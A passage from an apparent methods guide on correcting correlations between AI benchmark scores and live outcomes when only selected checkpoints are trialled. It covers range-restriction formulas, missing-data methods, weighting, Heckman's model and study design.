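### Testing the corrections on real people

Researchers can rarely check a corrected correlation, because they would need data on the people whom selection removed. One exception is a sample of Scottish children born on the first day of even-numbered months, whose results closely matched those of the whole birth cohort. The data include scores on two intelligence tests, teachers' ratings of self-confidence and originality, and height. Survivors who took part in a follow-up study at age 77 had scored 0.74 and 0.65 standard deviations higher on the two childhood tests than survivors who did not.

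Psychologists tested the corrections by using only the participants' childhood data to estimate correlations they already knew from the full sample. None of the corrections worked consistently. For one intelligence test, some estimates were too high and others too low. For the other, every estimate was too low because the participants' scores had almost the same spread as the full sample's. That test had a few unusually high scores, which can keep *u* close to 1 despite heavy selection. A few exceptional checkpoints in a pool can have the same effect.

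The psychologists then simulated similar selection in a second dataset with 42 ability tests. About two-thirds of the correlations were stronger in the selected samples than in the full one. After a full Case II correction, 68% of the estimates were still more than 10% away from the full-sample value, and 47% were more than 20% away. For Case IV, the figures were 90% and 72%.

These results probably make the formulas look worse than they are. The second dataset was small, so chance shifted many of the correlations, and a 10% margin is tiny for a correlation near zero. But the scores were close enough to normal that most researchers would not have worried about their shape. A developer with 20 finalists would have even more trouble with chance, and often with less regular score distributions.

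### The dispute over personnel tests

Hunter's team warned that psychologists had been correcting too little for range restriction. Fifteen years later, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that the field had systematically overcorrected. After they changed or dropped the corrections, most of the common selection methods still ranked high, but their estimated correlations with job performance fell by 0.10 to 0.20.

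They argue that *u* is close to 1 in most studies of hiring tests, because these studies examine people who already have the job and whom the employer chose by other means, such as an interview. Selecting on one measure barely narrows the spread of another unless the two are very strongly correlated. If an employer hires the top 10% by a measure that correlates at 0.50 with a perfectly reliable test, *u* for the test is still 0.89. If the test's reliability is 0.80, *u* is 0.91. Sackett and colleagues found no correlation much above 0.50 between different kinds of selection method.

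By this reasoning, the value of 0.67 in the Employment Service data is implausible. Hunter's team had calculated that if employers hired the top 10%, suitability would have to correlate at 0.91 with true ability. The figure of 0.67 was also estimated indirectly. No applicant data existed, so Hunter pooled employees from many jobs and treated their spread as the spread of applicants for each job. Sackett and colleagues report that *u* was 0.94 in 264 later studies from the same programme.

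The choice of *u* matters more here than the choice of formula. The operational validities in the table are all based on an average correlation of 0.26 and the same correction for noise in the ratings.

| *u* for the test scores | Case II | Case IV |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

Switching from Case II to Case IV raises the estimate by 0.12 when *u* is 0.67 but makes almost no difference when *u* is 0.94. Hunter's team may therefore have chosen the right formula and still overestimated the correlation.

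Sackett and colleagues advise making no correction in studies of existing employees when there is no trustworthy estimate of *u*. They accept that this underestimates the correlation, but expect the error to be small compared with the overestimate from a bad correction. Oh, Le and Roth (2023) challenged this reasoning in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*. Other critics warned against assuming that range restriction is never a problem in such studies and pointed out that selection also narrows the range of job performance. Sackett's team replied that they favour correction whenever the necessary information exists, and that their advice was about meta-analyses, where the original studies often don't report how the employees were hired.

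The critics' point about job performance is important for AI developers. In the staff-rating example with a true correlation of 0.30, *u* for the proxy is 0.98, but the correlation among finalists is 0.21. Selection can therefore change the correlation even when it hardly narrows the range of proxy scores (*u* close to 1). If the release decision traded the proxy off against other strengths, leaving the correlation uncorrected can also cause a much larger error than it usually does for hiring tests.

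### Borrowing *u* from another population

The dispute arose because researchers rarely had the *u* they needed and took it from other sources. Sackett and colleagues criticize five ways of doing this, each with a close equivalent in AI development.

| Source of *u* | Personnel example | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| The few studies that report it | A European meta-analysis had figures for 20 of its 120 studies and applied them to all | Using *u* from projects with complete logs |
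| The share selected | Colleges made offers to 62% of applicants, which implies a *u* of 0.65 for SAT scores, but the actual value was about 0.83 | Dividing the number of live trials by the number of training runs |
| People pooled across jobs | Hunter's 0.67 | Pooling released models of every size |
| Published norms | Test publishers' figures for a broad group | Using the spread of scores on a public leaderboard |
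| An assumption | A meta-analysis of interviews assumed that employers had hired 5% of applicants | Guessing how strict the selection was |

*Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* argues that the main difficulty in correcting for range restriction is identifying the right reference population, which for a hiring test is everyone who applied for the job. For personality tests, the spread of scores among applicants for a particular job is on average only 4% smaller than in published norms.

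AI developers usually know what share of candidates they selected and can estimate *u* from it, but the estimate depends on how closely the test matched the actual basis for selection. The Copilot team took about one candidate to a live trial for every nine training runs. If the 19-case test had been the only filter, that share would imply a *u* of about 0.41, and Case II would raise the test's correlation with retained characters from 0.1 to 0.24. If the test instead correlated at only 0.50 with whatever decided which candidates went to trial, *u* would be 0.89 and the corrected correlation would be 0.11. Neither corrected figure is reliable, because Case II assumes that the test alone decided the selection.

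Pooling models of different sizes in the reference group makes *u* too small, because it inflates the group's standard deviation. In the earlier example of two model sizes, the proxy had a standard deviation of 1 within each size and 1.80 across both. Suppose finalists of one size have a standard deviation of 0.9, and their proxy scores correlate with outcomes at 0.37. Dividing by the standard deviation within that size, which is the right reference, gives a *u* of 0.9 and a corrected correlation of 0.40. Dividing by the pooled standard deviation gives a *u* of 0.5 and a corrected correlation of 0.62.

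A developer who didn't save the scores of discarded checkpoints but still has their weights can rerun the benchmark on them instead of borrowing *u*. The new scores will have different random errors from the scores used for selection, but their spread comes from the right population.

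## Treating unmeasured outcomes as missing data

Suppose a developer saved the proxy scores of all 200 checkpoints but ran live trials only for the 20 finalists. In a table with one row per checkpoint, the outcome column would have 180 blank cells. General statistical methods for missing data can be applied to such a table, and they handle more situations than the correction formulas do. The right method depends on why the cells are blank.

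### When the reason for the gaps can be ignored

The statistician Donald Rubin set out the basic condition in *Inference and missing data* (1976). Outcomes are *missing at random* if, given everything on record, whether anyone measured an outcome does not depend on its value. Let *m* be 1 for a checkpoint with a measured outcome and 0 for the rest. If the proxy *x* is the only thing on record, the condition is

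$$P(m = 1 \mid x, y) = P(m = 1 \mid x)$$

Under direct selection, the unmeasured outcomes are "missing at random", a misleading name because the top tenth of checkpoints is far from a random sample. If two checkpoints have the same score, the developer trials both or neither, however well each would have done. Selection on several logged scores also meets the condition, as long as the analysis includes all of them. An analyst who uses maximum likelihood or Bayesian methods can then ignore how the gaps arose, provided that the selection rule and the relation being estimated share no parameters.

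The condition fails if the decision was based on unrecorded knowledge that helps predict the outcome. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* gives the example of a subjective judgement that nobody turned into a score.

Logging the reasons for stopping trials can help satisfy the missing-at-random condition. The Copilot team stopped four live trials early, mostly because interim results were poor, so the missing final outcomes would probably have been bad. An analysis that includes only the proxy scores violates the condition, but one that also includes the interim results that led to each decision satisfies it. Testing the condition would require the missing outcomes, so the developer has to know how the decisions were made.

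### Maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. A discarded checkpoint contributes only the probability of its proxy score. A finalist also contributes the probability of its outcome given that score:

$$L = \prod_{\text{all 200}} f(x_i) \times \prod_{\text{20 finalists}} f(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Under the normal model, the two products have no parameters in common, so the developer can maximize each separately. The first gives the standard deviation of the proxy across all candidates, *S*<sub>x</sub>. The second is an ordinary regression among the finalists, which gives a slope *b* and a residual variance *s*<sub>e</sub>². The estimated correlation across all candidates is

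$$\hat\rho = \frac{b\,S_x}{\sqrt{b^2 S_x^2 + s_e^2}}$$

If the finalists' standard deviations are *s*<sub>x</sub> and *s*<sub>y</sub>, then *b* is *rs*<sub>y</sub>/*s*<sub>x</sub> and *s*<sub>e</sub>² is *s*<sub>y</sub>²(1 − *r*²). Substituting these and cancelling *s*<sub>y</sub> gives the Case II formula, where *u* is *s*<sub>x</sub>/*S*<sub>x</sub>. In the running example, the slope is 0.70 and the residual variance is 0.51, so the estimate is 0.70/√(0.49 + 0.51), or 0.70.

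When the gaps are more scattered, the likelihood doesn't split so neatly. The *EM algorithm* (for expectation–maximization) then finds the estimates in repeated rounds:

1. Start from a guess at the means, variances and covariances.
2. For each blank cell, use the current regression line to calculate the expected outcome. Its expected square is the square of that value plus the residual variance.
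3. Recalculate the means, variances and covariances as if the table were complete.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The residual variance in step 2 is essential. Without it, the 180 outcomes the developer filled in would all lie exactly on the line, and the correlation would be 0.95 instead of 0.70.

The algorithm can also be slow. In the running example, it reaches the answer in one round if it starts from the finalists' own regression line. From a poor start, the part of the error that is slowest to shrink falls by only 0.4% per round and takes about 170 rounds to halve. A program that stops when the changes between rounds are small may therefore stop too early.

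A Swedish driving-test trial allowed a rare check of correction methods against real outcomes. Learners normally have to pass a theory test before they take the practical one, but in 2006 the road administration let 2,254 people take both, whether or not they passed the theory test. *A comparison of two approaches to correction of restriction of range* (Wiberg and Sundström, 2009) correlates their theory scores with the number of faults they made in the practical test. The correlation was −0.28 among everyone and −0.12 among the 1,535 who had passed the theory test. From the data on those who passed, Case II estimated −0.24 and the EM method estimated −0.28, the same as the correlation among everyone.

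The match is probably a coincidence. With one proxy and a normal model, maximum likelihood should give the same answer as Case II. But Wiberg and Sundström describe filling in the missing results with values exactly on the regression line. With about a third of the results missing, this imputation alone would turn −0.24 into roughly −0.29. The fairer result is −0.24, still far closer to the true value than −0.12.

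### Multiple imputation

*Multiple imputation* fills the blanks with plausible values, scatter included, and does so many times over. It has three steps.

1. **Impute.** Fit the regression among the finalists. Draw a slope, an intercept and a residual variance at random from the range of values that the data support. Fill each blank with the prediction from that line plus a random residual. Do this, say, 20 times, with fresh draws each time, to produce 20 complete tables.
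2. **Analyse.** Calculate the correlation in each complete table.
3. **Pool.** Average the 20 correlations, usually after a transformation (Fisher's *z*) that makes their errors closer to normal.

The variance of the pooled estimate has two parts. *W* is the ordinary sampling variance within a complete table, and *B* is the variance of the estimates between tables. With *M* tables, the total is

$$T = W + \left(1 + \frac{1}{M}\right)B$$

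If the finalists' data barely constrain the line, the random draws differ widely, which makes *B* large and the interval wide. Case II gives the same correlation in large samples, but the developer has to calculate the interval separately.

Both missing-data methods can use every logged score at once, so the developer doesn't have to choose between Case II and Case III. If all candidates have all the scores, maximum likelihood gives the Pearson–Lawley correction. Maximum likelihood can also handle selection in several stages, where only the candidates that survive have later scores, provided that each cut depended on scores already in the log.

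*A Comparison of Three Approaches to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Schober and Spiel, 2016) works through an invented example with 50 applicants to a college. The college interviews all of them but ignores the interview scores and admits the 25 who score at least 100 on an aptitude test. Among those admitted, later achievement correlates at 0.28 with the test and at 0.34 with the interview. Maximum likelihood raises these correlations to 0.51 and 0.43, and multiple imputation raises them to 0.50 and 0.43. The test becomes the stronger predictor because selection had restricted the test scores far more than the interview scores.

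### How large the errors are

Pfaffel and colleagues also compared the methods in a simulation. They generated 5,000 datasets of 500 candidates for direct selection and another 5,000 for indirect selection, with true correlations from 0.10 to 0.90. They kept the outcomes of 10% to 90% of the candidates, deleted the rest, and tried to recover the full correlation. The table gives the standard deviation of the errors. "Formula" is Case II for direct selection and Case III for indirect selection.

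| Share kept | Direct: formula | Direct: maximum likelihood | Direct: imputation | Indirect: formula | Indirect: maximum likelihood | Indirect: imputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.237 | 0.238 | 0.227 | 0.168 | 0.131 | 0.126 |
| 30% | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.105 | 0.076 | 0.059 | 0.060 |
| 50% | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.065 | 0.048 | 0.037 | 0.038 |

The methods are equally precise under direct selection, as the algebra implies. Under indirect selection, the missing-data methods are more precise because Case III does not use the discarded candidates' proxy scores and estimates the relation between *x* and *z* from the selected group alone. When 30% of candidates are kept, the gain in precision is about the same as from adding two-thirds more finalists, and storing the discarded scores is much cheaper than adding those finalists.

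On average, the estimates were almost unbiased when at least 30% of candidates remained. With 10% kept, they were too low by 0.02 to 0.06. Pfaffel and colleagues advise against correcting when fewer than 30% remain, though they warn that leaving a correlation uncorrected is more likely to lead to a wrong conclusion. It seems better to report the corrected value with its interval, however wide. By the 30% rule, neither the running example nor the Copilot project would qualify for a correction.

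Developers also have fewer systems than these simulations assumed. In *Accuracy of Range Restriction Correction with Multiple Imputation in Small and Moderate Samples*, Pfaffel and Spiel (2016) tested imputation with 50 and 100 candidates. When direct selection kept 20 of 100 and the true correlation was 0.40, the estimates were 0.08 too low on average and had a typical error of 0.37. The method's estimated standard error averaged 0.30, about a fifth too small. When selection kept 10 of 50, it was about 30% too small. Imputation's intervals reflect the uncertainty that selection adds, but they are still too narrow when so few candidates are selected.

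When the only recorded outcome is a yes or no, such as whether a version beat the baseline, imputation can use logistic regression, which predicts the probability of success. According to *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, imputation has a large advantage over Case II for outcomes that are naturally yes or no. When the yes or no comes from cutting a continuous outcome at a threshold, as "beat the baseline" does, the two methods were about equally precise when 30% to 40% of cases were kept. Small samples are a worse problem. Pfaffel and Spiel excluded any sample with fewer than three successes or fewer than three failures, a rule that would have excluded Meta's eight public trials, which had seven wins and one loss.

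### Weighting by the chance of measurement

Maximum likelihood and imputation both extend the finalists' regression line to the discarded checkpoints. *Inverse-probability weighting* avoids this by weighting each measured system by 1/*π*, where *π* is its chance of having been measured, so that systems representing many unmeasured ones count more.

Suppose a developer has 200 checkpoints and trials 80 of the 100 with the highest proxy scores and 20 of the other 100, chosen at random within each half. Each upper-half result is weighted by 1.25 and each lower-half result by 5, so both halves have a total weight of 100, as in the full population. The weighted correlation estimates the correlation across all 200 checkpoints, even if the relation between proxy score and outcome is curved. However, the 100 weighted trials give only about as much precision as 64 trials of checkpoints drawn at random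 from all 200.

Weighting cannot correct for a strict cutoff. Every finalist was certain to get a trial and so has a weight of 1, which leaves the correlation at 0.37. The discarded checkpoints had no chance of a trial, so no finalist can represent them. Maximum likelihood can still produce an estimate, but only by assuming that the fitted line continues below the cutoff, where no outcomes were measured to check it.

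An occasional exception to the cutoff doesn't help much. If 19 finalists have weights of about 1 and one low scorer got into a trial on a 1% chance, the low scorer has a weight of 100, and the effective sample size of all 20 systems is about 1.4. The developer would need to give low scorers a reasonable chance of a trial from the start.

### Heckman's model for unrecorded judgement

None of these methods works if staff chose checkpoints partly on a hunch that nobody logged and the hunch was informative. The economist James Heckman developed a model for this kind of problem in the 1970s. It describes the outcome and the decision together. The outcome is *y* = *a* + *bx* + *e*. A checkpoint gets a trial if its proxy score, some other recorded influence *w*, and an unrecorded hunch *v* together exceed a threshold. The model assumes that *e* and *v* are jointly normal, and their correlation,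 θ, measures how much the hunch reveals about the outcome beyond the proxy. Among the checkpoints that got a trial,

$$E[y \mid x, w, \text{trial}] = a + bx + \theta\,\sigma_e\,\lambda$$

Here σ<sub>e</sub> is the standard deviation of *e*, and λ is the average hunch among trialled checkpoints with that *x* and *w*. The formula for λ is the same as for the survivors' average score under direct selection, but *p* is now the checkpoint's chance of a trial. λ is larger when *p* is smaller, because a checkpoint that was unlikely to get a trial needed a more favourable hunch to get one.

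The developer first uses all the candidates to estimate each one's chance of a trial from *x* and *w*, and converts that chance to λ. The developer then regresses outcomes on *x* and λ among the trialled checkpoints. The coefficient of *x* estimates the slope without the effect of the hunch.

The model requires *w* to affect which checkpoints get a trial but not their outcomes. A limit on evaluation capacity might serve as *w*. Suppose a checkpoint with a given proxy score has a 10% chance of a trial in weeks with few free slots and a 40% chance in weeks with many. Then λ is 1.76 in the weeks with few slots and 0.97 in the weeks with many. If θ is 0.5 and σ<sub>e</sub> is 0.71, checkpoints trialled when slots are few will do 0.28 standard deviations better than those with the same score trialled when slots are many. The model's estimate of the strength of the hunch comes from that gap. Detecting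 the gap reliably would take about 80 trialled checkpoints from each kind of week, but the whole Copilot project had 24 candidates in live trials.

Capacity could also be an invalid choice of *w* for other reasons, some of which the developer can check. The share of candidates that got a trial should clearly differ between tight and generous weeks, while the proxy scores of all candidates, including discarded ones, should be similar. Higher scores in generous weeks may mean that the team requested more slots because it had promising checkpoints. Capacity must also be unrelated to how outcomes are measured. The Copilot trials measured each candidate against the production model of the time, so if slots became more plentiful as that model improved, candidates from generous weeks would look worse for a reason unrelated to hunches. Comparing only weeks with the same production model would fix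 this. The most credible limits come from outside the team, such as another product's experiment taking up the available users. Even then, no test can prove that capacity is unrelated to the unpredicted part of the outcome.

Without such a variable, λ depends only on the proxy score. The model can then separate the hunch from the proxy only because λ is a curve and the outcome is assumed to be linear in the score. Any real curvature in the relation between score and outcome will look like selection. If outcomes level off at high scores, for example, the estimates will tend to imply that staff favoured checkpoints that do worse than their scores suggest.

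### How strong would the hunch have to be?

Most developers will have neither a complete log nor a convincing *w*. They can still do a *sensitivity analysis*, which means calculating how informative the unrecorded judgement would have to be to change their conclusion.

Suppose a developer finds a correlation of only 0.10 among 20 finalists and is thinking of dropping the test. The finalists are the top tenth by an overall judgement *z* that nobody recorded. Their average proxy score is 1.05 standard deviations above that of all candidates. Selecting on the proxy alone would have made it 1.755, so under the normal model the judgement correlated with the proxy at 1.05/1.755, or 0.60. Its correlation with the outcome is unknown, but it follows from the true correlation and θ:

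$$\rho_{yz} = 0.60\,\rho_{xy} + \theta\sqrt{(1 - 0.60^2)(1 - \rho_{xy}^2)}$$

The developer puts this into the formula for indirect selection, sets the correlation among finalists to 0.10, and solves for the true correlation at each value of θ.

| θ | True correlation between proxy and outcome |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 |

When θ is zero, outcomes are missing at random given the proxy, and the estimated correlation is 0.12, the same as Case II would give. For the true correlation to be 0.30, θ would have to be about 0.35, and for it to be 0.50, θ would have to be about 0.88.

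The developer can judge which of these values is plausible by comparing them with what staff trials can achieve. In the earlier example, staff ratings correlated at 0.80 with the outcome. If the staff's judgement here were equally accurate and the proxy's true correlation were 0.30, the formula above would give a θ of 0.81. Much less accurate staff could therefore have hidden a true correlation of 0.30, so the developer shouldn't drop the test on this evidence. Hiding a correlation of 0.50 would require more accurate staff than those in the example.

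Chance adds to this uncertainty. With 20 independent finalists, the 95% interval around 0.10 runs from −0.36 to 0.52, which is wider than the range in the table. The developer should therefore repeat the calculation for both ends of the interval. A larger trial of finalists chosen in the same way would narrow the interval but would provide no information about θ.

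## Designing a study that can measure the correlation

If a developer chooses some of the systems for live trials at random, the staff's hunches don't affect that choice, so it no longer matters how accurate the hunches are. The developer has to plan the random selection before the trials begin, along with several other steps that are easy at that stage but often impossible later.

### The decision, the population and the log

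The developer should first write down which decision the correlation will inform, because that determines which population to study. If the benchmark will only be used to rank finalists, the developer can study finalists alone and skip the correction for range restriction, but the study has to be larger. Measuring a correlation of 0.37 to within about ±0.2 takes around 75 finalists, while measuring a correlation of 0.70 with the same precision takes only 28 randomly drawn candidates.

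The next step is to log every candidate, including those nobody expects to keep. Each entry should record the parent model, the training run, every score with the version of the test that produced it, and the reason for keeping or discarding the candidate. The log should also include any exceptions to the cutoff. Staff should enter their ratings before they see any live results, because those results could influence the ratings.

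### Which systems to test on users

During the Second World War, the US Army let 1,036 men enter pilot training regardless of their aptitude scores. As Carretta and Ree (2021) recount in *Correction for Range Restriction*, analysts later looked at only the men who would have met the standards in force at the end of the war, and found that one test correlated negatively with success in training. Among all 1,036 men, the same test correlated positively with success, and every test in the battery was a valid predictor.

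A developer can do something similar with 20 live trials. The table compares several ways to allocate them among the 200 checkpoints in the running example, where the true correlation is 0.70. It assumes that each sample shows exactly its expected correlation.

| Checkpoints tested | Raw correlation | Analysis | 95% interval for all 200 | Assumes a straight line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 0.37 | Case II | −0.21 to 0.92 | Yes |
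| 20 at random | 0.70 | None needed | 0.37 to 0.87 | No |
| Top 10 and 10 of the rest at random | 0.78 | Weighting | roughly 0.2 to 0.9 | No |
| Top 10 and 10 of the rest at random | 0.78 | Case II | 0.43 to 0.86 | Yes |
| Top 10 and bottom 10 | 0.90 | Case II | 0.49 to 0.85 | Yes |

Testing 20 random checkpoints is much more informative than testing the top 20, but on average it would include only one of the ten best-scoring checkpoints, and the developer probably wants to ship one of those ten. The mixed design tests all ten and still covers the rest of the range.

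The raw correlation in the mixed design is too high because half of the trials come from the top 5% of checkpoints. This makes the proxy scores more spread out than among all 200, with *u* at 1.28. Weights can undo this. Each of the top ten was certain to get a trial and has a weight of 1. Each of the other 190 had a chance of 10/190, so each one tested has a weight of 19 and stands for itself and 18 untested checkpoints. With these weights *w*, the correlation is

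$$r_w = \frac{\sum w_i (x_i-\bar x_w)(y_i-\bar y_w)}{\sqrt{\sum w_i (x_i-\bar x_w)^2\,\sum w_i (y_i-\bar y_w)^2}}$$

where the averages use the same weights. By the usual approximation, 20 trials with such unequal weights are worth only about 11 random ones. If the developer instead tested ten of the top 50 and ten of the other 150, the weights would be 5 and 15, and the trials would be worth about 16 random ones.

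Weighting can add more error through noise than it removes by reducing bias. *On the estimation of inclusion probabilities for weighted analyses* (2026) took 55 correlations among traits such as age, diet and smoking, and compared estimates from part of a health study with the values in the full study. The unweighted estimates were closest on average, because selection had barely distorted them. In the running example, too, the inflation of 0.08 is smaller than the noise that weighting adds. Case II removes the inflation and adds less noise, if the relation is linear. It seems best to use Case II for the main estimate and the weighted correlation as a check, since a large difference between the two would suggest that the relation is curved.

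The developer can also use the proxy scores of the untested checkpoints to improve the weights. *Raking* adjusts the weights until, for example, the weighted average and spread of the tested checkpoints' scores match those of all 200. *Generalized raking and stabilized weights for regression modeling in two-phase samples* (2026) recommends raking over plain weighting because it gives more precise estimates.

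Testing only the best and the worst systems gives the narrowest interval in the table. In *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* (Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues, 2024), the standardized relation between age and brain volume was 60% stronger in samples with many young and many old people than in samples with a bell-shaped age distribution. Detecting it reliably took fewer than 100 people, compared with about 200 for the bell-shaped samples. This helps someone who only wants to know whether a relation exists.

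*Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (Preacher, Rucker and colleagues, 2005) recommends the design mainly for pilot studies, which look for the presence and direction of an effect. Preacher and colleagues note that the range-restriction formula can correct the inflated correlation, but they had not seen any recent study use it that way. Leaving out the middle scores is a serious problem if the proxy may stop working at high scores.

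### Weak and risky candidates

A random draw will include poor checkpoints, and some users will have to put up with them. The developer can reduce the number of users each one affects by spreading the same users over more candidates. Suppose live trials have a reliability of 0.80 and the proxy correlates with true success at 0.78. If the developer tests 40 random candidates instead of 20, with half as many users each, reliability falls to 0.67. But after correction for noise in the outcomes, the lower end of the confidence interval for the correlation rises from 0.42 to 0.50.

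Some candidates, such as a coding agent that sometimes deletes files, should not reach the public. The developer can still try them in a limited internal trial, with employees or volunteers in a closed environment. If the testers, tasks, trial length or measure of success differ from those in real use, the result is only another proxy, and the writer must say so wherever the correlation appears. The trial's result counts as the real outcome only if the decision is about internal use, as with a tool that only employees will have.

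A benchmark's correlation with internal results can differ substantially from its correlation with real outcomes. Suppose the benchmark correlates with real outcomes at 0.70, and internal results correlate with real outcomes at 0.80. If the benchmark and internal results are related only through real outcomes, they will correlate with each other at 0.56.

Combining internal results for weak candidates with live results for strong ones can bias the correlation. Suppose a study includes the ten systems with the highest proxy scores and ten chosen at random, and the top ten should do about 1.5 standard deviations better. Suppose also that employees are more forgiving than users and rate every system half a standard deviation too high. If only the random ten get the internal trial, the measured gap shrinks by a third, and the proxy looks weaker than it is. The developer can avoid this by putting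 all 20 through the internal trial and the safe ones through a live trial as well. Comparing the two results for the safe systems then shows how well internal results predict live ones, at least among systems safe enough to release.

If some candidates are too dangerous even for an internal trial, the study covers only those that passed the safety screen, and the report should state how many failed it.

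### Fresh scores and a fixed analysis

After choosing the systems, the developer should rerun the benchmark on all of them with fresh items, because the top ten owe part of their original scores to luck. Preacher and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases measured twice, with a correlation of 0.80 between the two measurements. Of the 500 cases in the top and bottom quarters on the first measurement, only 346 were in either quarter on the second. The developer should also keep the original scores, because they determined each checkpoint's chance of a trial and therefore its weight.

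The fresh items must not depend on the candidates or their relatives. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, used models from five families to help choose its questions. Meta's models scored 0.12 higher on questions chosen without using a Meta model, and DeepSeek's and xAI's models scored 0.07 higher on questions chosen without using models from their own families. Sampling noise was about 0.03 to 0.04 per model. The effect persisted for relatives that had played no part in choosing the questions, but it was negligible for the OpenAI and Google families.

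Before any outcomes arrive, the developer should also write down the planned analysis, including the proxy, the outcome, the type of correlation, the weights and the treatment of trials that stop early. A developer with five offline tests and four live measures has 20 pairs to choose from. If none of the tests predicted anything and the pairs were independent, there would still be a 64% chance of finding at least one correlation significant at the 5% level. With 20 systems, the strongest correlation would be about 0.5 in size by chance alone. The developer can still explore other pairs, but should confirm any surprising result on new systems.

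### Counting runs and families

The intervals so far assume independent systems, but checkpoints of one training run resemble one another. Suppose a study has *n* checkpoints, with *m* from each run. Let *c*<sub>x</sub> be the correlation between proxy scores of checkpoints from the same run, and *c*<sub>y</sub> the same for outcomes. The effective number of systems is then roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,c_x c_y}$$

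The table applies this to 20 checkpoints, with *c*<sub>x</sub> and *c*<sub>y</sub> equal.

| Source of the 20 checkpoints | Within-run correlation 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 runs, one each | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 runs, two each | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| 4 runs, five each | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 runs, ten each | 6 | 4 | 2 |

With 11 effective systems, the 95% confidence interval around an observed correlation of 0.70 runs from 0.17 to 0.92. With five, it runs from about −0.5 to 0.98, which is too wide to establish whether the correlation is positive or negative.

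Spreading the trials over many runs from the start is better. If the 200 checkpoints came from 40 runs of five, the developer could draw 20 runs at random and then one checkpoint from each. Every checkpoint would have a 1/2 × 1/5, or one in ten, chance of being drawn, the same as in a simple random draw of 20 checkpoints. If some runs have more checkpoints than others, the chances differ and the weights have to reflect that.

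When several checkpoints do share a run, the developer can get a more honest interval by resampling whole runs:

1. Draw as many runs as the study has, at random and with replacement, keeping all the tested checkpoints of each.
2. Recalculate the correlation.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, is an example of mild dependence. It compares ideas in 1,200 pairs, in groups of six that share the same background literature. Resampling whole groups instead of single pairs made the confidence intervals of four models 11% to 27% wider and left the models' ranking unchanged. With five checkpoints per run and a within-run correlation of 0.9, the standard error would roughly double. Resampling also needs a reasonable number of runs. Four runs give only 35 different combinations,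 and the interval is likely to be too narrow.

Models from different developers can be related too. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 public models that shared an architecture and descended from only six separately trained models. Its tests can detect such relationships when the ancestry is unknown. The tests showed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was not independent of Meta's Llama 2. An outside researcher should therefore resample families of models rather than single models.

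In a correlation across systems, the effective number of independent models depends on whether related models have similar overall scores and outcomes. *Hidden Clones* (2026) calculated that 17 vision-language models were worth fewer than three independent voters, because they tended to get the same questions wrong. That figure is too low for such a correlation, because even unrelated models fail on the same hard questions.

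The correlation between proxy and outcome may also differ across runs and within a run. Kang and colleagues found that, in studies with repeated brain scans, assuming the same effect between people as within one person over time can weaken the measured effect. They recommend estimating the two separately. Doing so would show a developer how useful the proxy is for choosing a run and for choosing a checkpoint within that run, although the second estimate may be imprecise. For example, *Computational Typology* (2025) found a clear correlation between two grammatical features across language families, but its estimate within families was 0.50, with an interval from −0.67 to 0.98.

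### Model research as causal inference

A correlation measures how well a proxy predicts outcomes among existing systems. Developers often have a different question, which is whether a change that improves the proxy will also improve the outcome. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for such questions. It describes a model by its training recipe, ψ, and defines the effect of a change *a* on an outcome *y*, written τ(*a*, *y*; ψ), as the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it. The ideal experiment would be to train many large models with and without the change. Hardly anyone can afford that, so researchers use cheaper substitutes, each of which adds assumptions.

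König and colleagues sort the resulting threats into four types. *Statistical validity* asks whether the estimate is reliable, *internal validity* whether it reflects a real causal effect, *external validity* whether the effect carries over to the recipe of interest, and *construct validity* whether the study measured the intended change and outcome. If researchers experiment on small models, the main threat is to external validity, since the effect may differ at full size. If they replace the outcome with a cheaper one, *y*′, the main threat is to construct validity. The substitute is valid for a given change only if

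$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \tau(a, y'; \psi)$$

A high correlation does not guarantee this, since a change such as longer answers can raise a reward model's scores without helping users. Results from a small internal trial may correlate weakly with real outcomes because they are noisy, yet still satisfy the condition because the noise averages out over many trials. A developer who plans to optimize against a proxy therefore needs experiments that change the system and measure both *y* and *y*′.

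Comparing existing public models avoids the cost of training new ones but can weaken internal validity. For instance, newer models differ from older ones both in architecture and in how closely their training data resemble the benchmarks, so researchers may credit the architecture with gains that came from the data. Private testing, as on Chatbot Arena, can also make some providers' training choices look better than they are. Pooling many families of models makes the estimate more precise, but the result is an average that may not hold for the family the developer cares about.

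Every strategy faces some threats, and König and colleagues advise researchers to combine several strategies where they can. Their framework lists the threats but doesn't estimate their size, so it can't replace the formulas for selection. It also doesn't address whether the original outcome was a good choice. A cheap test can be a good substitute for an expensive one even if neither measures what users need.

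### Matching the correction to the selection rule

Carretta and Ree pair each way of selecting employees with a suitable correction. The table does the same for AI systems and adds situations that rarely arise in hiring.

| How systems got into the study | Expected distortion | Usable correction | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff on the proxy score | Correlation shrinks, keeps its sign | Case II or maximum likelihood | Proxy scores of all candidates |
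| Cutoff on another recorded score | Usually shrinks, but can rise or reverse | Case III or maximum likelihood | That score for all candidates, and preferably their proxy scores |
| Several recorded scores, added or in stages | Can shrink sharply or reverse | Pearson–Lawley, maximum likelihood or multiple imputation | Every score used, for all candidates that reached that stage |
| Unrecorded judgement | Unknown size and direction | Sensitivity analysis; Case IV or Heckman's model if their assumptions are credible | All proxy scores, plus reliabilities (Case IV) or something that affected only who got a trial (Heckman) |
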